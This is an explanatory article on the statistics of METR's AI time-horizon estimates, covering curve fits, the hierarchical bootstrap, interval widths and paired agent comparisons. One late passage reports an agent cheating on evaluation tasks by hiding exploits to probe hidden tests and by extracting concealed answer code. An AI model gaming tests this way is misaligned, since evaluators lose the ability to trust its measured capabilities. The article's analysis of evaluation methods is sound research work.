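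The shared slope is the better default for comparing recent agents, especially at 80 percent. It has predicted best among Barry's curves, and ordinary software can fit it. It also prevents an agent from appearing less reliable merely because it improved on long tasks. However, each new agent slightly changes the shared slope and therefore all the earlier horizons, so anyone publishing a series should either recalculate them each time or fix the slope in advance. They should also report each agent's raw success rates on short and long tasks, because this method hides an unusual slope.

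Model 1 is preferable for horizons between about 2 and 30 minutes, or for trends that run through that range. Model 2 takes much more work to fit, but it is worth the effort for questions about the tasks themselves, such as which ones are harder than their length suggests or how much success rates vary among tasks of equal length. The abilities from either model are enough to track general progress without stating horizons in minutes.

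Isotonic and local regression are most useful as checks on the fitted curve. If they depart from it in the same way for many agents, as they do on tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, the curve shape shared by all agents needs to change. A departure for only one agent is more likely to be noise.

Someone who needs a rough 99% horizon should calculate it with both the logistic and the Weibull curve and report the whole range.

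## The hierarchical bootstrap, step by step

The horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite, whichever curve METR fits, and METR has only one suite. The bootstrap treats that suite as a stand-in for the wider population of tasks it came from, and draws new samples from it.

Suppose an agent attempts ten unrelated tasks once each and passes seven. To make one bootstrap resample, we draw one of the ten results at random, record it, put it back, and repeat until we have ten draws. Some results will come up more than once and others not at all, so the resample might contain six passes or nine. After thousands of resamples, the middle 95 percent of the success rates run from 40 to 100 percent, which is the bootstrap interval for the agent's true success rate. We put each result back because ten draws without replacement would always return the original ten results.

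### METR's procedure

METR's results aren't unrelated slips, since runs belong to tasks and tasks belong to families. Its bootstrap is hierarchical, meaning that it draws at each of these levels in turn:

1. Draw families with replacement, as many as the suite contains. For TH1.1, this means 79 draws from 79 families.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks with replacement, as many as the family contains.
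3. Within each drawn task, draw runs with replacement, as many as the agent made.
4. Recompute the family weights.
5. Fit h and β to the resample, and calculate the 50% and 80% horizons.
6. Repeat many times, sort the horizons, and cut off 2.5 percent at each end.

METR does this separately for each agent. Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 resamples, so the interval runs from about the 250th to the 9,750th value in the sorted list. UCSB Library's *07 bootstrapping*, a university lesson, teaches the same percentile method with 1,000 resamples, using the 25th and 975th values as limits. More resamples make the limits more stable. In about 95 percent of cases, the lower limit falls between the true 2.2nd and 2.8th percentiles of the bootstrap distribution with 10,000 resamples, and between the 1.5th and 3.5th with 1,000.

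A typical resample of TH1.1 omits about 29 of the 79 families and includes about 21 of them at least twice.

### One resample worked through

The following invented suite has four families. The agent makes four runs at each task.

| Family | Task | Human time | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | P1 | 15 minutes | 4 of 4 |
| Puzzles | P2 | 15 minutes | 4 of 4 |
| Puzzles | P3 | 4 hours | 4 of 4 |
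| Puzzles | P4 | 4 hours | 2 of 4 |
| Web | W | 15 minutes | 3 of 4 |
| Data | D | 4 hours | 2 of 4 |
| GPU | G | 4 hours | 0 of 4 |

Each puzzle has a weight of 1/√4 = 1/2, and the other tasks have a weight of 1. The weighted success rate is 87.5% at 15 minutes and 41.7% at 4 hours. Because there are only two task lengths, the best-fitting logistic curve passes exactly through both rates. Its slope is 0.82, its 50% horizon is 160 minutes, and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

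Suppose the four family draws are Puzzles, GPU, Puzzles and Web, so the resample contains Puzzles twice and omits Data. The next table shows one possible outcome of drawing tasks and then runs.

| Drawn family | Drawn tasks | Passes in the four drawn runs |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, first copy | P1, P3, P3, P4 | 4, 4, 4, 3 |
| GPU | G | 0 |
| Puzzles, second copy | P1, P2, P2, P4 | 4, 4, 4, 1 |
| Web | W | 2 |

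Task P4 appears in both copies of Puzzles. The bootstrap resamples its four runs, two passes and two failures, separately for each copy, and here it draws three passes in one copy and one pass in the other. Resampling runs can't change the pass rates of P3 and G, because each task's runs all had the same result.

If each copy of Puzzles counts as a family of four, the weights stay at 1/2. The weighted success rate is (4 × 1/2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 3 = 83.3% on the five 15-minute tasks and (1/2 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.25) + 0) / 3 = 50% on the five 4-hour tasks. The 50% horizon is therefore 240 minutes, 1.5 times the original estimate, mainly because the resample includes the agent's best family twice. The slope falls to 0.58 and the 80% horizon to 22 minutes.

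The weights could also treat the two copies as a single family of eight, with a weight of 1/√8 per task. The 50% horizon from the same draws would then be 157 minutes instead of 240. In a large suite, merging the copies reduces the influence of repeated families and would narrow the intervals by nearly a fifth. METR says it recomputes the weights but doesn't specify whether it merges the copies, so anyone reimplementing the procedure would need to check.

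An early version of METR's code didn't recompute the weights. Kwa and colleagues included this bug among the real software issues they used to compare maintainers with contractors. A maintainer fixed it in 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes and produced a solution that still needed changes.

### Why METR resamples families and not only runs

If METR resampled only the runs, an agent that passed every run on some tasks and failed every run on the others would get an interval of zero width, because every resample would reproduce the original data. But a different set of tasks could give that agent a very different horizon.

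The design effect measures how much information repeated runs lose by agreeing with one another. If n runs of one task have a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent runs. The n runs are therefore worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The table shows this number for METR's earlier practice of eight runs per task, its newer practice of six, and an unlimited number.

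| Correlation | 6 runs | 8 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | unlimited |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A correlation close to 0.8 between runs of the same task is realistic near an agent's horizon. In METR's GPT-5 example, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each task in the mixed third has a 50 percent chance of success, the correlation is 0.67. If their chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, it is 0.78. Eight runs of a task near the horizon then provide about as much information as 1.2 to 1.4 independent runs, so METR lost almost no information by reducing the number of runs to six.

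*Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), a post on the job site Indeed's engineering blog, describes the same structure of independent inputs with several correlated outputs each. It points out that AI evaluators have an advantage over medical researchers because they can repeat a task, whereas a patient can't be made to develop a disease again. But repeated runs add little information when their results are highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, the design effect means that eight runs of one task provide only as much information as 1.2 runs on unrelated tasks.

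Results on tasks in the same family are also correlated, though less strongly, so treating them as independent would also make the bootstrap's intervals too narrow.

### Counting the same variation twice

Resampling at all three levels creates the opposite error. A family's average result already reflects which tasks METR happened to include and how their runs turned out, so drawing whole families, with their tasks and runs unchanged, reproduces all the variation. Drawing tasks again within each family counts the variation between tasks a second time, and drawing runs again counts the variation between runs a third time.

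To see how much this matters, suppose that, for tasks near the horizon, 30 percent of the variance in results lies between families, 50 percent between tasks in the same family, and 20 percent between runs of the same task. Results then have a correlation of 0.8 between runs of the same task and 0.3 between runs of different tasks in the same family. Suppose also that each family has three tasks with eight runs each, roughly the average in TH1.1. The table gives the width of the interval for the agent's average success rate under different kinds of resampling.

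| What the bootstrap draws | Width relative to the correct interval |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 0.12 |
| Tasks, ignoring families | 0.76 |
| Whole families | 1.00 |
| Families, then tasks | 1.12 |
| Families, then tasks, then runs | 1.12 |

METR's three levels make the interval about 12 percent too wide in this example. Horizon intervals are measured on a logarithmic scale, so one that should extend by a factor of 2 in each direction would extend by a factor of about 2.2. The excess depends on how similar the tasks within a family are. It falls to 4 percent if 60 percent of the variance lies between families and 20 percent between tasks, and rises to 30 percent if none lies between families and 80 percent lies between tasks. Nearly all of the excess comes from drawing tasks, because eight runs leave little run-to-run variation to count again.

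Drawing whole families is simpler than METR's method and has a better theoretical basis. For data with two levels, the recommended equivalent is to draw inputs and keep all their outputs. METR's method is still much better than resampling only runs, and it errs toward overstating uncertainty. If the code merges repeated families when it recomputes the weights, that could cancel most or all of the excess.

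### Percentile limits and small numbers of families

The interval also depends on the method used to turn the sorted horizons into limits. UCSB Library prefers the percentile method because it works whatever the shape of the bootstrap distribution. The documentation of Ictonyx, a Python package for comparing machine-learning models, calls it adequate for symmetric distributions but recommends a corrected version, BCa, for most purposes. The percentile method always produces a range, but if the distribution is lopsided, the chance that the range contains the true value may not be 95 percent.

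Skewness in hours or minutes is not a problem in itself, because the percentile method gives the same interval whether it sorts horizons or their logarithms, and taking logarithms removes much of the skew. But METR's distributions for strong agents remain lopsided even after taking logarithms. For Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1.1, the upper limit is 2.3 times the estimate of 320 minutes, while the lower limit is the estimate divided by 1.9.

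It isn't obvious which side of the interval should be longer. The bootstrap suggests that an estimate can overshoot the true horizon by a factor of 2.3 and undershoot it by a factor of 1.9, so the true horizon could be 2.3 times shorter than the estimate or 1.9 times longer. That gives an interval of 140 to 602 minutes, compared with METR's published 170 to 729. This reversed interval, called the basic bootstrap, assumes that errors have the same spread whatever the true horizon is. That assumption is doubtful here because the spread grows as horizons approach the end of the suite, which is a reason to keep the upper side long.

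BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) intervals adjust the percentiles for a bootstrap distribution whose median differs from the original estimate, and for a spread that changes with the true value. METR could calculate the second adjustment by leaving out one task family at a time. BCa would be a useful check for strong agents, but it can't provide the missing information about longer tasks.

A more basic problem is that the interval is too narrow when there are few families. Resampling F families shrinks the estimated variance by a factor of (F − 1)/F, and the percentile method doesn't widen the interval to account for estimating that variance from few families. For an average over similar families, the two effects together make the interval about 2 percent too narrow with 79 families and nearly 40 percent too narrow with five. For a strong agent, the relevant number is closer to the number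 of families with long tasks, because the short tasks can't show where success falls below half.

Unequal family sizes make this worse. A resample of TH1.1 has a 37 percent chance of omitting any particular family and a 26 percent chance of including it at least twice. Omitting or repeating a family with a single task hardly changes the results, but doing so with a family of 20 tasks can change them at several task lengths at once. The weights reduce this effect but don't remove it.

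Unlike METR's logistic fit, isotonic fits need a different bootstrap because they respond less smoothly to the data. Halving their error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for a logistic fit. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* proposes drawing only n^(2/3) items from a dataset of n, which would be about 37 of TH1.1's 228 tasks.

### Slopes of the wrong sign

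Some resamples don't have a meaningful horizon. In the invented suite, there is a 1 in 16 chance that every one of the four family draws is Data or GPU. All the tasks in such a resample take 4 hours, so no slope can be estimated.

Another resample might contain Web three times and Puzzles once, and the only puzzles drawn might be 4-hour ones. If the agent passes 75% of the 15-minute runs and 87.5% of the 4-hour runs, the fitted success rate rises with task length. The slope β is −0.31, and the usual formula gives a 50% horizon of 25 seconds, even though the curve gives the agent a better than even chance on every task longer than that. This resample therefore has one of the lowest horizons in the sorted list, despite the agent's unusually good result on long tasks.

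Kwa checked the original results on a small part of the suite, starting from the 32 tasks that METR had kept fully private and leaving out SWAA and RE-Bench. METR's script stopped with an error because what Kwa called the time horizon slope was sometimes negative. Kwa may have meant the slope of horizon growth over time rather than that of a success curve, but excluding so many tasks can make either slope negative. When Kwa suppressed the errors and used the 2024–2025 trend, the 80 percent interval for the arrival of a one-month horizon ran from early 2026 to mid-2047. Kwa considered this consistent with the main result but uninformative.

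Statistical software often lets users discard invalid resamples, as Stata's bootstrap command does with its reject option. This is reasonable when the fit fails for an arbitrary reason, such as a numerical error, but misleading when the slope has the wrong sign. For a strong agent, the wrong-sign resamples are the ones in which it did best on long tasks, so discarding them lowers the upper confidence limit and makes the horizon look more certain than it is.

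A better rule is to require β to be zero or more. If the best allowed slope is zero, the curve is flat, and the horizon is infinite if the agent's average success rate is above 50 percent and zero if it is below. Percentile limits can still be computed with such values, unlike a useful mean or standard deviation. If fewer than 2.5 percent of resamples give an infinite horizon, the upper limit is finite. If more do, the interval correctly has no upper limit. The analysis should also report how many resamples gave a flat curve.

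Small positive slopes need attention too, because the horizon grows without limit as the slope approaches zero from above. In its comparison of domains, METR excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half the agents had slopes below 0.25 per doubling of human time (0.36 per unit of natural log time), because it judged that task length was then too weakly related to success for a time horizon to be meaningful. That rule applies to whole benchmarks, and using it to drop individual resamples would again remove the longest horizons.

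Such failures should be rare with the full suite, because most agents pass nearly all the SWAA tasks and fail many of the longest tasks in the suite. This keeps the slope positive even when a resample contains an unusual mix of task families.

### What the interval refers to

METR's interval shows how much the horizon would vary if METR replaced the whole suite with new families from the same source. In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa illustrates this with Claude Opus 4.5, whose interval on the original suite ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In 2.5 percent of resamples, the tasks were hard enough to put the horizon below 1 hour 49 minutes.

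METR's staff and contractors wrote and collected the tasks rather than drawing them at random from a list of all software work, and Kwa concedes that the distribution behind the suite is not very well defined. The interval therefore can't measure how the horizon would change on tasks that METR would not have included, such as projects that require working with other people.

The move from TH1 to TH1.1 partly tested the intervals. If both suites came from the same source, the new estimates should usually fall inside the old intervals. This should happen more often than with an entirely new suite, because 155 of TH1.1's 228 tasks were already in TH1, some of them in revised form. METR lists old and new estimates for seven agents, and six of the new estimates fall inside the old intervals. The exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose estimated horizon fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6,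 below the old lower limit of 4.0.

One miss in seven could be chance, but the changes also followed a pattern. The horizons of both GPT-4 versions fell, by 35 and 57 percent, while those of all five later agents rose. METR concluded that the added tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty, as is natural when a suite is updated without rigid selection criteria. METR had also changed the software that runs the evaluations, which explains a smaller part of the difference. A bootstrap of TH1 could not have accounted for either change, because it resamples only the tasks and results already in TH1.

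### Comparing two agents

The separate intervals are a poor guide to whether one agent is better than another, because the largest source of uncertainty, the choice of tasks, affects all agents in similar ways. Kwa and colleagues explain that a suite with unusually easy tasks for their length would raise every agent's horizon. In the invented example, drawing Puzzles twice would also help a second agent that is good at puzzles, so the ratio between the two horizons would change less than either horizon.

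METR's separate bootstraps lose this connection. The first resample for agent A contains different tasks from the first resample for agent B, so dividing one horizon by the other often compares an easy suite with a hard one. A paired bootstrap keeps the connection:

1. Draw one set of families and tasks, and use it for both agents.
2. If the bootstrap also resamples runs, draw them separately for each agent, since A's third run has no special relation to B's third run.
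3. Fit both curves and record the ratio of B's horizon to A's.
4. Repeat, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the ratios.

If the whole interval is above 1, the data support a longer horizon for B. As before, drawing whole families and keeping all their tasks and runs would avoid counting variation twice.

The gain depends on how strongly the errors in the two horizons are correlated. Suppose A has a horizon of 60 minutes and B has one of 120 minutes, and each interval runs from half the horizon to twice the horizon. The intervals are then 30 to 120 minutes and 60 to 240 minutes, which overlap widely.

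| Correlation between the errors | 95% interval for B's horizon divided by A's |
|---|---|
| 0 (separate resamples) | 0.75 to 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 to 4.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 to 2.7 |

The data can show that B is better if the errors in the two agents' horizons have a correlation of 0.7, but not if the agents are resampled separately. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between agents in which tasks they could complete. That figure can't be used directly as the correlation between horizon errors, because part of it comes from short tasks being easier for every agent. Kwa describes the error bars for comparisons as only "a bit smaller" than those for single agents, and sees little point in asking whether a new agent is 10 or 20 percent ahead. Under the assumptions in the table, a 20 percent lead would be clear only if the correlation between horizon errors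 were above about 0.96.

When METR changed its evaluation software from Vivaria to Inspect, it compared scores under the two with a paired t-test, which checks whether the average task-by-task difference is larger than chance would explain. GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes under Vivaria (interval 4.2 to 18.1) and 6.0 minutes under Inspect (interval 2.8 to 12.4). Although these intervals mostly overlap, GPT-4o scored significantly higher under Vivaria on the paired test. So did OpenAI's o3, whose intervals overlapped even more. The intervals allowed for a new suite of tasks, but both runs used the same tasks, so the intervals greatly overstated the uncertainty in this comparison.

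The paired t-test treats tasks in the same family as independent and compares average scores instead of horizons. A paired bootstrap over families would avoid both problems.

The same reasoning applies to the growth trend. An error that multiplies every agent's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, so Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any single horizon. This kind of error cancels in the interval for the doubling time only if each resample uses the same tasks for all agents. Success curves with a shared slope require common resamples anyway, because the slope is estimated from all the agents together.

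## How wide the published intervals are, and why

Until mid-2025, METR's 95 percent intervals typically ran from about half to about twice an agent's horizon. Kwa gives this rule of thumb in the January 2026 note for METR and adds that the intervals are wider for newer agents because the suite is running out of tasks hard enough for them.

| Agent | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper ÷ lower limit | Upper limit ÷ estimate | Estimate ÷ lower limit |
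|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | TH1 | 1 h 45 min | 50 min to 3 h 15 min | 3.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | 12.0 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 12 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | TH1.1 | 17.4 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

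The last two columns are equal when an interval extends equally far in both directions on a logarithmic scale. They are nearly equal for Claude Opus 4.1, but for later agents the upper side is longer.

METR announced Claude Mythos Preview's horizon only as "at least 16 hours", and the table's figure of 17.4 hours comes from the data file. When METR added this agent to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1. The estimates in the first three rows are slightly too long because they predate the March 2026 correction of the regularisation mistake.

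The two rows for Claude Opus 4.5 show that adding tasks narrowed the interval. TH1.1 has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or more as TH1, and the ratio of the upper limit to the lower fell from 11 to 4.3. But for Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, the ratio is 12 on the same suite.

Kwa insists that these error bars reflect METR's actual uncertainty. Kwa wrote "I really have no idea" whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

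METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, an agent it had already tested, covers a factor of 12. For comparison, Planned Obsolescence recounts that Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60 percent chance that it would lie between 15 and 40. If that forecast follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its 95 percent range covers a factor of about 10, slightly less than METR's interval.

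### How a shallow curve widens the interval

A bootstrap resample changes an agent's success rates, and the slope determines how far the horizon moves in response. Suppose new data raise the agent's log-odds of success by the same amount, δ, at every task length. At the old horizon h, the log-odds rise from 0 to δ. The new horizon h′ is the length at which they are zero again:

β(log h − log h′) + δ = 0

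h′ = h × e^(δ/β)

Since e^δ is the odds of success at the old horizon after the change, the horizon is multiplied by those odds raised to the power 1/β. If success at the old horizon rises from 50 to 60 percent, the odds there become 1.5. The horizon then becomes 1.5 times as long if the slope β is 1, and almost doubles if β is 0.6.

| New success rate at the old horizon | β = 1.4 | β = 1.0 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.6 |
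|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | × 1.15 | × 1.22 | × 1.29 | × 1.40 |
| 60% | × 1.34 | × 1.50 | × 1.66 | × 1.97 |
| 70% | × 1.83 | × 2.33 | × 2.88 | × 4.11 |

A fall to 45, 40 or 30 percent divides the horizon by the same factors.

Claude Opus 4.6's interval looks less extreme on the scale of success rates. It runs from 5.3 hours, where the agent's fitted curve predicts 62 percent success, to 66 hours, where it predicts 27 percent. That drop of 35 percentage points covers a factor of 12 in time because the curve's slope is 0.59. At a slope of 1.4, the same drop would cover a factor of less than 3.

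Slope also helps explain why Claude Mythos Preview has a narrower interval than Claude Opus 4.6 despite its longer horizon. If the 35-point stretch were the same for both agents, Mythos Preview's steeper slope of about 0.80 would reduce the ratio of the upper limit to the lower from 12 to 6.5, which is the ratio published for Mythos Preview. The exact match is a coincidence, because the two agents' results also differ in other ways.

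### What happens near the end of the suite

TH1.1 has about as many long tasks per doubling of human time as it has on average across its range. The suite has 31 tasks between 8 and 30 hours, or about 16 per doubling, compared with an average of 15 per doubling from one minute upwards. The larger problem is that it has no tasks longer than 30 hours. Claude Mythos Preview's curve predicts 39 percent success even on 30-hour tasks, so the suite has no tasks that this agent is expected to fail nearly always.

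The standard large-sample formula for logistic regression shows how this affects the interval. The standard error of the natural logarithm of the horizon is approximately

(1/β) × √[(1 + m²/s²) / I]

- I is the sum of p(1 − p) over all independent results, where p is the predicted chance of success. Each result counts most (0.25) at the horizon and hardly at all where the agent is almost certain to pass or fail.
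- m is the distance on the logarithmic scale between the horizon and the average task, with each task weighted by p(1 − p).
- s is the spread of the tasks around that average, with the same weights.

When an agent's horizon is in the middle of the suite's range of task lengths, m is close to zero and only the slope and I affect the interval's width. As the horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks, I shrinks because about half the informative tasks are missing, and m grows because the remaining ones are all shorter than the horizon. The fit then extrapolates beyond most of its data, so an error in the slope causes an error in the horizon.

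We can quantify this with an idealised suite whose tasks are spread evenly over a logarithmic scale of human completion time, with 14 tasks in every fourfold range. Each task counts as one independent result because repeated runs mostly agree.

| Horizon | Slope | Longest task | Approximate 95% interval | Upper ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.8 | 30 hours | 29 minutes to 2.1 hours | 4.2 |
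| 12 hours | 0.8 | 30 hours | 4.2 to 34 hours | 8.0 |
| 12 hours | 0.6 | 30 hours | 3.3 to 44 hours | 13.5 |
| 12 hours | 0.6 | 300 hours | 4.9 to 29 hours | 5.9 |

The first row reproduces the old rule of half to twice the horizon. The third row resembles Claude Opus 4.6, with a ratio close to the published one. In that row, the informative tasks are centred on about 2 hours, far below the 12-hour horizon. Adding tasks of up to 300 hours at the same density would cut the ratio by more than half, even with an equally shallow curve.

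The formula gives intervals that are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, but METR's extend further above the estimate than below it on that scale, because calculating the horizon involves dividing by the slope. Suppose that the many shorter tasks fix Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at 70 minutes and only the slope is uncertain. The 50% horizon is then 70 minutes × 4^(1/β), which is 11.8 hours at a slope of 0.6. It falls to 6.6 hours at a slope of 0.8 and rises to 37 hours at a slope of 0.4.

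Under the same assumption, METR's limits of 5.3 and 66 hours correspond to slopes of 0.92 and 0.34. Both slopes are roughly the same distance from 0.6, so fairly symmetrical uncertainty about the slope is enough to produce the lopsided interval.

The suite has tasks both shorter and longer than the agent's 80% horizon, and the interval for that horizon is roughly even in ratio terms. It runs from 27 to 170 minutes, which is the estimate divided by 2.6 to the estimate multiplied by 2.4. For an agent this close to the limit of the suite, METR's data constrain the 80% horizon more tightly than the 50% horizon, at least if the logistic curve has the right shape.

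The weakest systems have the same problem at the other end of the scale. Kwa says the error bars are "super wide" without the SWAA tasks, which last only seconds. But Kwa says it hardly matters for the long-run trend whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 or 3 seconds. A sixfold uncertainty at the top of the chart matters more, because people use those estimates to judge what current agents can do.

### How much a handful of tasks can change

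METR tested how sensitive its horizon estimates are to individual tasks by leaving out those whose instructions and solutions are public, in case agents had seen them in training. The public tasks are 1 of the 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all 5 RE-Bench tasks, or about 15 percent of TH1.1. For most agents, the 50% horizon changed by no more than 5 to 10 percent. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40 percent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

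Barry compared the agent with Claude Opus 4.5 and traced this almost entirely to RE-Bench. The earlier agent already passed every run on one of the five tasks, and the other four account for most of the improvement.

| Public task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: train a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: programming contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
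| RE-Bench: small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: repair scrambled embeddings | 50% | 100% |
| HCAST: symbolic regression, level 2 | 0% | 83% |
| HCAST: local research, "which does worse" | 0% | 0% |

Four tasks can have this much influence because they take humans 8 hours, close to the agent's horizon, where results count most. Judging by their names, each is also the only task in its family, so the family weighting doesn't reduce its influence.

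In the idealised suite, with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, changing one 8-hour task from all failures to all passes lengthens the horizon by about a quarter. Claude Opus 4.6's curve predicts 56 percent success at 8 hours, and the agent beat that by 44 points on three of the four RE-Bench tasks and by 30 points on the fourth. These differences add up to changing about 1.6 tasks from failure to success. Removing the four tasks would shorten the horizon by roughly a third, which is most of the drop METR found.

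The change looks much smaller when expressed as a success rate. Without the public tasks, the agent's 80% horizon was about 51 minutes, which implies a slope of 0.65. That curve predicts 42% success on 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, so an 8-point difference in predicted success shortens the horizon by almost five hours.

These results don't show that the agent had memorised the public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. In RE-Bench tasks, the agent tries to get the best possible result on a measurable goal, and Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually good at that kind of work in general. Barry thinks the drop illustrates how noisy the estimates are. The bootstrap interval already allows for such changes, because many resamples omit some RE-Bench tasks. The 7.2-hour estimate is well inside that interval, which runs from 5.3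 to 66 hours.

The private tasks nevertheless suggest less progress from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. On the full suite, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is about 2.4 times Claude Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours. On the private tasks, the ratio falls to roughly 1.5, if Claude Opus 4.5's horizon changed as little as most agents' did. Fitting the private tasks with one slope shared by all agents puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 5.8 hours. METR considers both choices reasonable, and together they bring the estimate close to the lower end of the published interval.

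When a few long tasks carry so much weight, how they are scored matters too. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1 and found that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public system it had evaluated with its standard agent software. On one task, the agent hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer.

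A bootstrap interval can't capture uncertainty about which successes to accept, because METR decides that before the procedure resamples the passes and failures. If an agent has a slope of 0.8 and a change in the scoring rules raises its success rate at the old horizon from 50 to 60 percent, the horizon rises by two thirds and the whole interval moves up with it.

### The objection that the frontier rests on 14 tasks

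In 2025, when the best agents had horizons of one to four hours, TH1 contained only 14 tasks of that length. In one of the critiques that Nguyen and Fithian list, the forum writer shash42 argued that this was very little data for a chart with so much influence on public debate.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows why having only 14 tasks of one to four hours is worrying. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes and its 80% horizon was about 15, which implies a slope close to 1. Its curve predicts an average success rate of 34 percent on these tasks, or about 5 passes out of 14. If one task went from always failing to always passing, the success rate would rise by 7 points. A horizon estimated from these tasks alone, with the same slope, would then lengthen by about a third, to roughly 80 minutes.

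However, METR's logistic fit also uses shorter and longer tasks. If an agent's slope is 1 and the suite's tasks are evenly spread, tasks within a factor of two of the horizon provide one third of the information I in the formula above, and tasks within a factor of eight provide 78 percent. With the shorter and longer tasks included, one extra success on a two-hour task lengthens Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated horizon by about 10 percent instead of by a third.

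The next table compares the resulting intervals, again with 14 independent tasks in every fourfold range.

| Tasks used for a 59-minute horizon | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Only the 14 tasks within a factor of two of the horizon | 20 minutes to 2.9 hours |
| All tasks, with a logistic curve | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |

On a logarithmic scale, the local estimate's interval is about 1.7 times as wide as the logistic one. A purely local method would give a somewhat wider interval still, because this calculation takes its slope from the full fit.

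The narrower interval depends on the logistic shape being right, so comparing the logistic fit with a local regression is a useful test. METR's local regression puts Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 67 minutes, close to the logistic curve's estimate of about 70. The comparison doesn't offer the same reassurance about the model's 50% horizon, because local regression doesn't always yield one.

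The objection is correct about the data near the frontier, but the effect on a single estimate is smaller than it implies. The objection applies more strongly to the agents of 2026. Longer tasks provided as much information as shorter ones for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but for an agent with a 12-hour horizon, most of the borrowed information comes from shorter tasks.

### The November 2026 update

By spring 2026, the limits of the suite were widely known. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) warned that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. METR responded with the much longer tasks of TH2. Kinniment and colleagues presented them on 20 November 2026, in work whose title describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The work includes robustness checks and separate appendices on time-horizon diagnostics and on how METR estimates task difficulty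 and measures how long people take.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it exceeds the range TH1.1 covers.

The idealised suite shows why METR needed longer tasks to measure such an agent. With a slope of 0.8 and no tasks above 30 hours, a 40-hour horizon would have a 95 percent interval of about 7 to 230 hours. Equally dense coverage up to 300 hours would narrow this to about 18 to 90 hours. Even with that coverage, "a working week" is best read as between half a working week and two working weeks.

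Adding longer tasks narrows the interval only if success rates keep falling as task length increases. If success rates were flat over some range of longer tasks, as they are between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons in that range would be uncertain however many tasks METR added. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing two diagnostic charts with any time horizon, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. One plots each task's estimated difficulty for AI against the time it takes humans. The other shows the success rates of successive agents at each task length, so that readers can see whether a jump in the horizon corresponds to a large or small improvement in success.

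The update also includes work that is hard to summarise as a time horizon. Newsroom America, drawing on MIT Technology Review, describes one exercise in which AI systems designed new evaluations. METR staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another exercise, AI systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR grades the evaluation designs against a quality standard instead of the time a human would take. It rates newer systems such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and systems from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

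### Which agents the intervals can tell apart

The published intervals are too wide to rank many of the agents reliably, but large differences are still detectable. The table below gives estimated ratios between the horizons of three pairs of agents on TH1.1, assuming that each interval is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. It includes results for uncorrelated errors and for errors with a correlation of 0.7, which is plausible because all the agents attempt the same tasks.

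| Pair | Ratio of 50% horizons | 95% interval, unrelated errors | 95% interval, correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.6 | 1.1 to 12 | 1.8 to 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.4 | 0.6 to 10 | 1.0 to 6.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.3 to 7.0 | 0.6 to 3.6 |

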